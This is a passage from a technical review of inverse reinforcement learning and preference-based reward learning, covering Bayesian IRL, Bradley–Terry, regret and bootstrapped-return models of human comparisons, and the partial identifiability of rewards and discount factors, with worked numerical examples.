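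To sample from the posterior, Ramachandran and Amir move in small steps between neighbouring reward functions on a grid and keep track of the optimal policy. A small step rarely changes the policy much, so each update takes little computation. In random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of the linear program, and the resulting policies had a lower loss. Their simulated agents didn't follow the assumed formula, as one was still learning and the other maximised its total reward over a fixed number of future steps. In this respect, the test was more demanding than Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's, although both agents came fairly close to optimal behaviour.

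Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis got much weaker results from the method. They started it from the linear program's solution, as Ramachandran had advised, but it improved on this solution only slightly. They blame its restrictive prior. However, they also replaced the original sampling procedure with their own and used different demonstrators, so the two sets of experiments don't show how well the method works in general.

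### Several demonstrators

Observers often have demonstrations from several people, or from one person doing several tasks. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) give each demonstration its own reward function, but assume that all the reward functions come from a common distribution, which the observer also has to estimate. This uses what the demonstrations have in common, which separate analyses would miss, while allowing for real differences that a single reward function would ignore. If nine drivers turn out to dislike motorways, the observer will initially expect the tenth to dislike them too, and revise that expectation if the tenth driver behaves differently.

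The prior on rewards also changes. In the softmax model, doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so an observer can't tell strong preferences from reliable choices. The new prior requires the rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1. This fixes their scale, so β measures only reliability.

In random MDPs with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task, the earlier sampler found better policies than the demonstrators', and the multitask version found even better ones. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks. A sampler that assumed a single reward function for all tasks slowly got worse as the number of tasks increased.

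Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf admit that the softmax rule is awkward and hard to justify, and they propose an alternative. The observer first estimates the agent's policy, then states how close to optimal that policy is likely to be. Suppose the observer in the two-reward example has established that the agent always waits. This policy loses nothing if the late reward is 10, and loses 1.76 if it is 4. If the observer believes that the loss the agent tolerates has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, there is an 83% chance that the tolerated loss is below 1.76, in which case the late reward must be 10. Otherwise both amounts remain equally likely. The probability of 10 is therefore 0.83 + 0.17/2, or about 0.91.

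The observer no longer has to specify how the agent's mistakes depend on Q-values, only how large a loss is plausible. When the demonstrations were long, this method also needed fewer samples than simple sampling with the softmax model, because it could draw policies directly from those that fit the data. It relaxes the assumption about the agent's reliability, but it still assumes that the agent's utility is discounted return, because it measures every loss that way.

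## Learning the same rewards from stated comparisons

An observer can show a person two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and ask which is better, rather than wait for the agent to act. This helps with tasks that people can recognise but not perform. For example, most people can tell which of two attempts by a simulated robot looks more like a backflip, even though few could steer the robot through one.

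### From an answer to a probability

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assume that a person adds up the rewards in each segment and usually prefers the higher total. If the totals are G(A) and G(B), the person prefers A with probability

exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

This is the logistic function of the difference G(A) − G(B). Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

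The totals can include discounting, with G(A) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) and t counted from the start of the segment. Christiano and colleagues don't discount, and they explain in a footnote that this assumes the person doesn't care when things happen within a segment. They add that discounting, or estimating the person's discount function, would also be reasonable. Their segments lasted one or two seconds, so the choice probably made little difference.

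In the two-reward example, suppose a person compares the complete trajectories. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 8.1 for waiting and 5 for taking, so the person prefers waiting with probability 0.957. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 waits with the same probability, so the answer "waiting is better" is exactly as informative as seeing that agent wait once. If the late reward is initially equally likely to be 10 or 4, the answer raises the probability of 10 to 0.87. Without discounting, the probability rises to only 0.79, because a person who doesn't discount would choose a late 4 over an early 5 more often than one who does.

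Christiano and colleagues fit a neural network to many such answers by looking for the rewards that make the answers most probable. An answer of "equally good" counts half for each segment. If the person can't compare two segments, they drop the pair, so the learned rewards will rank some options that the person couldn't. They also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Otherwise, a single mistaken choice between two very different segments would have a probability near zero and could distort the rewards.

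Contractors made 700 comparisons for each of several simulated robot tasks, which was enough for the program to learn most of the tasks. In all the experiments with real people, the comparisons for each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

Comparisons can also save a lot of computation. Bayesian IRL has to solve an MDP for every candidate reward function, because it needs the optimal Q-values. The Bradley–Terry model only needs sums. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, replaced the IRL formula with this model and drew 100,000 candidate reward functions for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that the usual method would need more than ten hours for one. (They also saved time by varying only the last layer of their network.)

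### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

If demonstrations and comparisons are both noisy choices based on return, an observer can use one to refine the reward estimate from the other. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) does this with a two-stage method called DemPref. The method assumes that a trajectory's return is w · Φ, where Φ is the vector of undiscounted feature totals along the trajectory and w is the vector of unknown weights.

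In the first stage, a person demonstrates the task. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(β_D w · Φ), where β_D measures how reliably the person demonstrates. The demonstrations give a rough distribution over the weights w. In the second stage, the person compares trajectories, and the probability of each answer follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same w but a separate reliability, β_R. The program picks pairs that will eliminate as many of the remaining candidate weights as possible, whichever answer the person gives.

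A demonstration conveys a lot at once, while a comparison conveys at most one bit. But people often control robots badly, and comparisons are easier to get right. In simulations, a program that started from one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a program without one learned from 30 in driving, 35 in a lunar landing and 20 with a robot arm. For the robot arm, which was the hardest to control, starting from three demonstrations worked less well than starting from one.

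Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person trained it once with Bayesian IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Significantly more of them thought the arm did the task better when trained with DemPref and preferred to use DemPref again. They didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, and some complained about the 45 seconds it took to generate each comparison.

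The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal. Palan and colleagues found that in several cases it had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. Their formula may also have contributed. The probability of a demonstration should be exp(β_D w · Φ) divided by the sum of the same expression over every trajectory the person could have chosen. That sum depends on w, but their printed update omits it, much as Ramachandran and Amir omitted the rejected actions. If one feature is the distance from the goal, its value is positive for every trajectory, so without the sum even the most direct route would count as evidence that the person likes to be far from the goal.

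Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2020) make the alternatives explicit in "Reward-rational (implicit) choice". They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options, where each option corresponds to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories:

P(c) = exp(β E[return | c]) / Σ exp(β E[return | c′]), where the sum is over all the options c′

A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, while a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. Switching off a robot is a choice to leave it where it is rather than let it continue. An observer can multiply the probabilities of all these choices because they depend on the same reward function.

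Combining demonstrations with comparisons requires the person to have the same preferences when giving each. Palan and colleagues cite a study by Chandrayee Basu and others which found that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. For those people, a demonstration and a comparison would be evidence of different rewards, and combining them could give a compromise that matches neither.

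### What a segment leaves out

A person judging a segment may care about what comes after it. In the two-reward example, suppose each segment lasts one step. The "take" segment contains the 5, while the "wait" segment ends before the 10 arrives, so their totals are 5 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a 0.7% chance that the person prefers the "wait" segment, although waiting is optimal at γ = 0.9.

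Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the total within a segment its partial return. They propose that people instead compare segments by regret, which measures how much the actions fall short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ γᵗ [V⋆(sₜ) − Q⋆(sₜ, aₜ)]

The probability of preferring A is then the logistic function of the regret of B minus the regret of A. In the example, taking has a regret of 8.1 − 5 = 3.1 and waiting has none, so the person prefers waiting with probability 0.957, the same as for complete trajectories. The two models give the same probability whenever the process is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end.

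Partial return and regret can rank shorter segments very differently. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, but the second has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a car speeding towards a wall has a higher partial return than one that escapes a crash with a scrape, as long as the segment ends before the first car hits the wall.

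Suppose people answer by regret, but a program assumes they answer by partial return. In the one-step example, the program could explain the answers with a reward of 0 for each step of waiting and −3.1 for taking the 5. These are the negated regrets, which researchers call advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of error. In this example, the mistake is harmless because an agent with these rewards waits. But subtracting 2 from every reward fits the answers equally well, because it lowers both one-step totals by the same amount. Waiting then has a return of −2 − 1.8 − 1.62 = −5.42 and taking the 5 has a return of −5.1, so the agent takes the 5.

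Knox and colleagues prove that partial return has this problem whenever segments have equal lengths, rewards are undiscounted and the agent can affect how long the process lasts. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, changing it to +1 doesn't affect any comparison but gives the agent a reason never to reach the goal. If people compared segments by regret, the change would alter which actions are optimal and therefore which segments people prefer. An observer with unlimited answers that follow the regret model can always find a reward function and discount factor with the same optimal policies as the person's.

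### A test with a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people. Participants learned to drive a van around a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and any other move cost a few dollars at most. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues removed participants who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 of the original 143.

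| Model | Average prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model predicted better, but neither model predicted well. A separate test supports the main idea more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

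When Knox and colleagues used the answers to learn rewards, both models led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 answers or more. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. This comparison included extra pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, the partial return model produced policies worse than driving at random.

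The study shows that people consider more than what happens in the segment, at least when they understand the environment. The effect on prediction is probably smaller than the study suggests, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs for which the models make different predictions. The game also suited the regret model because the participants had learned the rewards and practised driving, and the grid was small enough to compute the optimal values. In larger problems, using regret brings back the computation that Brown and Niekum avoided, since measuring it exactly means solving an MDP for each candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues used an approximation based on policies they had computed in advance.

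### Judging decisions or outcomes

Nothing in the delivery game depended on chance. When chance matters, comparing trajectories by their outcomes can give the opposite answer from comparing them by the agent's decisions. Suppose γ is 1, the late reward of 10 arrives with probability 0.6, and an agent waits but gets nothing. Waiting was a better decision than taking the 5, because it is worth 6 on average, but the outcome was worse. The partial return model compares outcomes and gives a 0.7% chance that a person prefers this trajectory to taking the 5, while the regret model compares decisions and gives 73%.

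Pitis objects for this reason to treating bare trajectories as objects of preference. A person might prefer A to B as an outcome and B to A as a decision. Unless the observer specifies which comparison they mean, the person's preferences then violate the basic requirement that nobody strictly prefers both A to B and B to A. Pitis notes that researchers have asked for preferences over actions, policies, and complete and partial trajectories, often without stating the assumptions they need. He instead uses prospects, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy. Prospects avoid the ambiguity but are hard to ask people about.

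Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the observer asks. Clear instructions might therefore remove the ambiguity. But judgments of outcomes that have already happened may reveal little about preferences over gambles, which an agent in an uncertain environment needs to know.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one wins r or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if r is 11 and worse if r is 9. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so their answers don't show which action is better. If the person makes random errors under the Bradley–Terry model, they would choose safety over a win about 12 times in 100,000 if r is 9 and about twice if r is 11. An observer could measure this difference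 in theory, but in practice ordinary carelessness would hide it.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that long trajectories can replace gambles. If the process repeats, an observer can ask the person to compare one win and one loss with two safe outcomes. The totals are r − 10 and 0, so the answer shows whether r is above 10. This works only if the person's utility is a sum of rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's coin collector, whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins, and a collector whose utility is the number itself both always prefer more coins to fewer. Their error-free comparisons of completed trips would therefore be identical, but they would accept different gambles.

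### People who misunderstand the environment

The regret model assumes that people know which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy consider this unrealistic, since one reason to build such programs is to help with decisions that people find hard. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, so the person prefers segments in which the robot moves left. A program that applies the regret model with the true layout would infer that the person values being on the left side of the grid.

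They propose to score a segment by its rewards plus the value that the person assigns to its last state:

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T)

They call this the bootstrapped return. The program learns r and V together, and V doesn't have to be correct. The person's mistaken belief shows up as a high V on the left side, while r still represents the goal. The program can then discard V and plan with r and the true layout.

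Marklund and Van Roy prove that, given enough comparisons, this recovers rewards that match the person's preferences over long-run futures. They compare those futures by their discounted returns as γ approaches 1, so the result doesn't cover someone with a fixed γ below 1. The proof also assumes that the person doesn't expect any segment to permanently change how often each state occurs.

The table shows their conclusions about whether each model recovers suitable rewards from unlimited data, if the program knows how the environment works.

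| How people actually choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, but it needs a lot of data. In a simulation with a 5 × 5 grid, the program needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both segments ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people do. Knox and colleagues had tried a similar score with the correct values for V and found it never led to better learning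 than regret did. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the bootstrapped model, with V equal to the optimal value.

### Discounting in practice

Many programs still add up rewards without discounting. For example, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a method for autonomous vehicles in which people choose the more ethical of two driving trajectories, and a Bradley–Terry model compares the trajectories' undiscounted total rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect that learning would work best if the model discounted rewards as the person does, but they call their advice on this speculative.

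For language models, the discount factor may have no effect. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known systems trained on human preferences up to 2022 used segments of a single step. The partial return is then one reward with weight γ⁰ = 1, so the comparisons contain no information about γ. The discount factor could still matter in later training if each word counts as a step and the answer gets one score at the end. With γ = 1, the score has the same weight whatever the answer's length. With γ = 0.99, a 100-word answer with a score of 1 is worth 0.37 at the start, while a 200-word answer with a score of 2 is worth 0.27, so training would favour the shorter answer despite its lower score.

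## What behaviour leaves undetermined

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, even if the observer has unlimited data. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Suppose for now that the agent discounts exponentially and that the observer knows γ, the transition probabilities, and the agent's exact policy.

### Potential shaping

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with Φ = 0 once the process has ended. Potential shaping changes the reward for each step to

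R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, this adds the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each γᵗΦ(sₜ) between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the process has ended and shrinks to zero if the process continues forever, as long as γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states. Every return from s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Likewise, all the Q-values in a state s fall by Φ(s), so the differences between them stay the same.

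In the two-reward example, an agent that waits passes through two more states before the process ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the first waiting state and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first waiting state | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
| First to second waiting state | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |
| Second waiting state to end | 10 | 0 | 10 |

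The return from waiting is 9 − 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, as before, and taking is still worth 5. The change gives the agent an extra 9 and subtracts 10 one step later, and these cancel only when γ = 0.9.

Φ must also be 0 where the process ends, so that any reward it adds along the way has been subtracted again by then. If Φ were 10 at the end and 0 elsewhere, taking would be worth 5 + 9 = 14 and waiting 8.1 + 7.29 = 15.39. The gap between them would shrink from 3.1 to 1.39.

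Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and showed that it preserves the optimal policies of every MDP. Designers can therefore use it to add rewards that guide a learning program without changing its goal. It also means that an observer cannot distinguish an agent with rewards of 0, 0 and 10 from one with rewards of 9, −10 and 10.

### What each behavioural model reveals

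*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out exactly which changes to the rewards an observer can't detect. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, the only two kinds are potential shaping and changes to how an action's reward depends on the next state that keep its expected value the same. For example, if an action leads to state A or B with equal probability, a reward of 4 for each produces the same behaviour as 8 for A and 0 for B. If rewards depend only on the state and action, potential shaping is the only ambiguity.

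It is easy to see why nothing else remains. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities reveal the differences between the Q-values in each state. If two reward functions R and R′ produce the same policy, their Q-values in a state s can therefore differ only by some number Φ(s) that is the same for every action. The optimal values of the state differ by Φ(s) too. An action's expected reward is its Q-value minus the discounted expected value of the next state, so

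E[R′] = E[R] + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping again, averaged over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents that maximise their return plus an entropy bonus, the model behind maximum causal entropy IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. If the observer sees only trajectories, the rewards for steps the agent can never reach are also undetermined.

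*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) measures the ambiguity by counting how many numbers the policy leaves free. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. The remaining 10, one for each state, correspond to the values of Φ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no estimation method can remove this ambiguity, because the data are the same under every reward function in the class.

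Economists often pick one member of the class by setting the reward for a reference action to zero in every state. In the two-reward example, this gives the negated regrets again, with 0 for waiting and −3.1 for taking the early reward of 5. These rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour, but they imply that it waits because it dislikes the early reward, not because it wants the late one. They would also predict the same behaviour if the late reward were a hundred steps away.

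Optimal behaviour reveals even less. Suppose the observer knows every optimal action in every state. Skalse and colleagues show that a new reward function R′ fits exactly when there is some function Ψ of states such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions only

One can choose the new value function Ψ freely, then give each optimal action the reward that makes the two sides equal and every other action any reward below the one that would make them equal. The all-zero reward fits only if every action is optimal. In the two-reward example, an agent that always waits shows that waiting is worth more than taking, but the gap could be 0.01 or 1,000. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, its behaviour reveals that the gap is 3.1.

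The extra information comes from the agent's mistakes, so it is hard to get from an agent that rarely makes any. At β = 10, the agent takes the 5 about three times in 100 trillion choices. No observer could measure that probability, so in practice the agent looks optimal. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) describes a similar problem for interacting agents, where the error bound for recovering exact rewards grows with the inverse of the smallest action probability. The paper instead looks for rewards that approximately preserve the agents' best responses to each other.

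Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, comparisons between segments of every length, including empty ones, determine the reward for every possible step. Potential shaping is then easy to detect. A person with the original rewards is indifferent between an empty segment and the first step of waiting, while a person with the shaped rewards almost always chooses the step, because it earns 9. But comparisons of only complete trajectories from the start don't reveal potential shaping if Φ is the same for all starting states.

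### When the ambiguity matters

These ambiguities do not matter if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because every reward function that fits the behaviour has the same optimal policies. They can matter a great deal if the environment changes.

Let Φ be −10 in the first waiting state instead of 10. The rewards for waiting become −9, 10 and 10, and the return is still 8.1. Suppose a shortcut then opens, so that waiting leads from the start directly to the second waiting state. With the original rewards, waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should wait. With the shaped rewards, waiting is worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so a program that had learned them would take the reward of 5.

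Rewards that depend on the next state are less reliable still. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability and earns 4 on average, the observer can't rule out rewards of 1,000 for A and −992 for B. If the action always leads to A in a new environment, its reward there could be 4 or 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the transition probabilities of some actions change, the expected rewards an observer learns for those actions can take any values. This result doesn't apply if rewards depend only on the current state and action, which is a good reason to define them that way when the problem allows it.

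Cao and colleagues connect the problem to Robert Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting. A model that describes how people behave under current policies may fail when the policies change, because people adapt. To predict how they will adapt, an economist needs to know what they want.

### Two discount factors or two environments

A change of environment can also help the observer tell which rewards an agent has. When the shortcut opens, an agent with the original rewards usually waits, while one with the shaped rewards usually takes the 5.

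Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for agents that maximise return plus an entropy bonus. Suppose two agents have the same unknown reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities, which the observer knows. If the two decision problems differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. The observer can't infer the constant from behaviour, because adding the same amount to every reward in an endless process doesn't change the agents' choices.

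To state the condition, let γ and E describe the first problem, and γ̃ and Ẽ the second. The problems are "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The left side is the general form of a change in rewards that has no effect on the first agent's behaviour, and the right side is the same for the second agent. A change escapes detection only if it has both forms. The condition says that only constants do.

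In terms of loans, the observer is looking for a change that is fair at two different interest rates. Suppose the observer in the two-reward example knows that the first two rewards for waiting are 0, but not the early reward x or the late reward y. One agent has γ = 0.9 and waits 95.7% of the time. Another has γ = 0.6 and waits 19.8% of the time. At β = 1, the logarithms of the odds of waiting are 3.1 and −1.4, so

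0.81y − x = 3.1 and 0.36y − x = −1.4

Subtracting gives 0.45y = 4.5, so y is 10 and x is 5. (The agents have nothing left to choose after the first step, so the entropy bonus doesn't affect the calculation.)

Two discount factors aren't enough if the first two rewards for waiting are also unknown. Adding 0.54, −1.5 and 1 to the three rewards changes the return by 0.54 − 1.5γ + γ², which is zero at both 0.9 and 0.6, so behaviour at those two discount factors can't reveal the change. Two discount factors do determine the rewards up to a constant in some other processes, such as one with two states where the agent can either stay or move to the other state.

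Even when the condition holds, the two problems may be too similar for the observer to learn much from imperfect data. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log-odds shifts the estimate of y by about 0.2. With 0.9 and 0.89, the same error shifts it by 5.6. It may also be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience by a known amount, so watching one person in two environments is usually more realistic.

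If an agent has a deadline, observing it in one environment can be enough to identify its rewards, because its last choice depends only on immediate rewards while its earlier choices also depend on future ones. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour before a deadline determines the rewards up to a constant if the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows any final reward. The agent must also be able to reach every state and sufficiently vary the time it spends in each.

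Assuming that rewards depend only on the state also helps, but it isn't always sufficient. Suppose a process alternates between day states and night states. Adding c to every day reward and subtracting c/γ from every night reward doesn't change behaviour, however many actions the agent has during the day or night, because the following night's loss, once discounted, exactly cancels each day's gain.

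Some research tries to learn less than the full reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing an agent in environments with linearly independent transition matrices can guarantee good behaviour in a new environment without fully identifying the rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead narrows the class of possible rewards with priors that favour simple structure, such as rewards that are mostly zero. This is reasonable if the observer has independent grounds to expect that structure, because the behaviour doesn't provide any.

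### When the discount factor is unknown

Now suppose that the observer doesn't know γ. In the two-reward example, even if the first two rewards for waiting are 0 and β is 1, the probability of waiting gives only one equation:

γ²y − x = 3.1

The early reward, the late reward and γ are all unknown. An agent with the same behaviour could have early and late rewards of 5 and 10 with γ = 0.9, 5 and 32.4 with γ = 0.5, or 5 and 8.1 with no discounting. It could also have an early reward of −3.1 with γ = 0, in which case the agent ignores the late reward.

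Economists study this problem as dynamic discrete choice. In their model, each option has a utility that depends on the state, plus a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. With a standard distribution for the shocks, the choice probabilities have the same form as those of an agent with an entropy bonus.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, show how much an observer has to assume to recover utilities from choices. For any discount factor, any distribution of the shocks, and any current and future utilities for one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the observed choices. The data therefore can't rule out any discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with an earlier version of this point, that every forward-looking agent behaves like some agent with γ = 0.

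Their proof works because an observer can attribute anything an agent does for the sake of future rewards to an immediate reward for the action itself. In the two-reward example, when waiting has a reward of 0 everywhere, an early reward of −3.1 explains the agent's behaviour at every γ.

According to Magnac and Thesmar, neither a known final date nor an option that ends all further choice solves the problem. In practice, many economists fix γ at a plausible value such as 0.95. In *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) object that this often has no economic justification, since estimates of discount factors vary widely between populations and types of choice.

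### Changing the future without changing the present

The observer can learn γ by finding situations that differ in their future rewards but not in their immediate ones. Suppose the same agent faces the two-reward choice with the late reward two, three or four steps away. The rewards stay the same, and waiting itself earns nothing. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the log-odds of waiting are

8.1 − 5 = 3.1, 7.29 − 5 = 2.29 and 6.561 − 5 = 1.561

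The log-odds fall by 0.81 and then by 0.729. The ratio of the second drop to the first is 0.9, which is γ. The observer doesn't need to know either reward, or even β, because multiplying all the log-odds by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. A fifth step of delay tests whether the agent discounts exponentially. If it does, the next ratio must also be 0.9.

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that a reward is the same in two situations. Abbring and Daljord give an example from a study of petrol stations that reward customers with points. Having more points doesn't make petrol more useful today, but it brings the next reward closer. If customers buy more often as they approach the reward, they must care about the future. In another example, patients on an American drug insurance plan paid 25% of the cost of their prescriptions until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then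 the full cost. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching that limit, while a forward-looking patient might cut back earlier.

Magnac and Thesmar had already proved that a restriction can determine γ, but theirs applies to a less natural quantity, the difference in value between two plans. The first plan is to choose an option now and the reference option next. The second is to choose the reference option both times. Both plans continue with the best choices afterwards. The restriction requires this difference to be the same in two states, which gives a linear equation with γ as its only unknown, so there is at most one solution unless the coefficient of γ is zero. Abbring and Daljord point out that the difference includes expected future values, so it's hard to think of real situations in which it stays constant while the future changes.

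They restrict immediate utility instead, and set the utility of the reference option to zero. The resulting equation isn't generally linear, so several discount factors can fit. In one of their examples, with three states and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices. An agent's response to a change in the future depends on how much the agent cares about the future and on how much the change affects the agent, which also depends on γ. So an impatient agent facing a large difference can respond exactly like a patient agent facing a small one.

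Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, only finitely many discount factors remain possible once values very close to 1 are excluded. In some problems there is only one. A well-known example is Harold Zurcher's decision about when to replace the engines in the fleet of buses he managed. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the future no longer depends on how worn the old engine was, and this makes the equation linear. The observer must still assume that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord admit is questionable.

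Using several restrictions can eliminate false solutions for the discount factor, although this is less reliable with limited data. In one example, the first restriction allows values of 0.17 and 0.90, and the second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only the true value of 0.90 satisfies both. But when Abbring and Daljord added sampling error to the choices, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction, and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. The two low values were then the closest match, though both are far from the true value. Abbring and Daljord recommend reporting the whole set of plausible values instead of a single estimate.

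Another advantage of exclusion restrictions is that data can contradict them. The model can fit any choices if it has no restrictions, but under an exclusion restriction there may be no discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that explains what the agent did. The observer then knows that some assumption is false. However, a false restriction can also fit the data and give the wrong γ.

### Estimating rewards and discounting together

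Assuming a simple formula for the rewards can serve the same purpose as an exclusion restriction. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) showed that an observer who assumes a formula with a limited number of unknown parameters can identify the discount factor.

Giwa and Lee (2021) apply this approach to IRL in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*. They use the maximum-entropy model with a weighted sum of known features as the reward, but discount the return. Their program starts with random weights and a random γ, then adjusts both step by step to make the observed trajectories more probable.

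The program for estimating the discount factor γ was tested in three simulated environments: a 5 × 5 grid, an underpowered car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, and a grid of 121 cells whose rewards depend on the distance to coloured objects. In the small grid, the estimates of γ were usually within 0.02 of the true value when most rewards were zero, and within 0.03 otherwise. For an agent with γ = 0.8, increasing the number of trajectories from 150 to 240 improved the estimate from 0.79 to 0.80. In the grid with coloured objects, the program's estimates were 0.45 and 0.89 for true values of 0.45 and 0.88, even though the rewards weren't a weighted sum of the features.

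These good results are consistent with Magnac and Thesmar's theorem, because the known features rule out most of the alternative reward functions. Giwa and Lee warn that different combinations of rewards and γ can make the same data equally probable, especially when many rewards are nonzero, and they leave the question of when this happens to future work. They also report only a selection of their runs. An observer studying a real person doesn't know the correct features in advance, and may attribute the effect of an omitted feature to impatience.

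### Separating rewards from the behavioural model

Every method so far assumes a behavioural model, and the results depend heavily on which one. Abbring and Daljord cite a finding by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that if the distribution of the random shocks is unknown, every γ between 0 and 1 remains possible, even given a formula for the rewards.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann took this problem to its limit in "Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018). They consider an observer who has to infer both the reward function and the planner, their name for the behavioural model. Many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. For example, here are three explanations for an agent that waits 95.7% of the time:

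- The rewards are 5 and 10, and the agent usually picks the better option.
- The rewards are −5 and −10, and the agent usually picks the worse option.
- The agent waits 95.7% of the time out of habit, whatever the rewards are.

Under the first explanation, helping the agent means making it wait every time, while under the second it means making it take the early reward. The third gives no guidance. More observations of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same choices.

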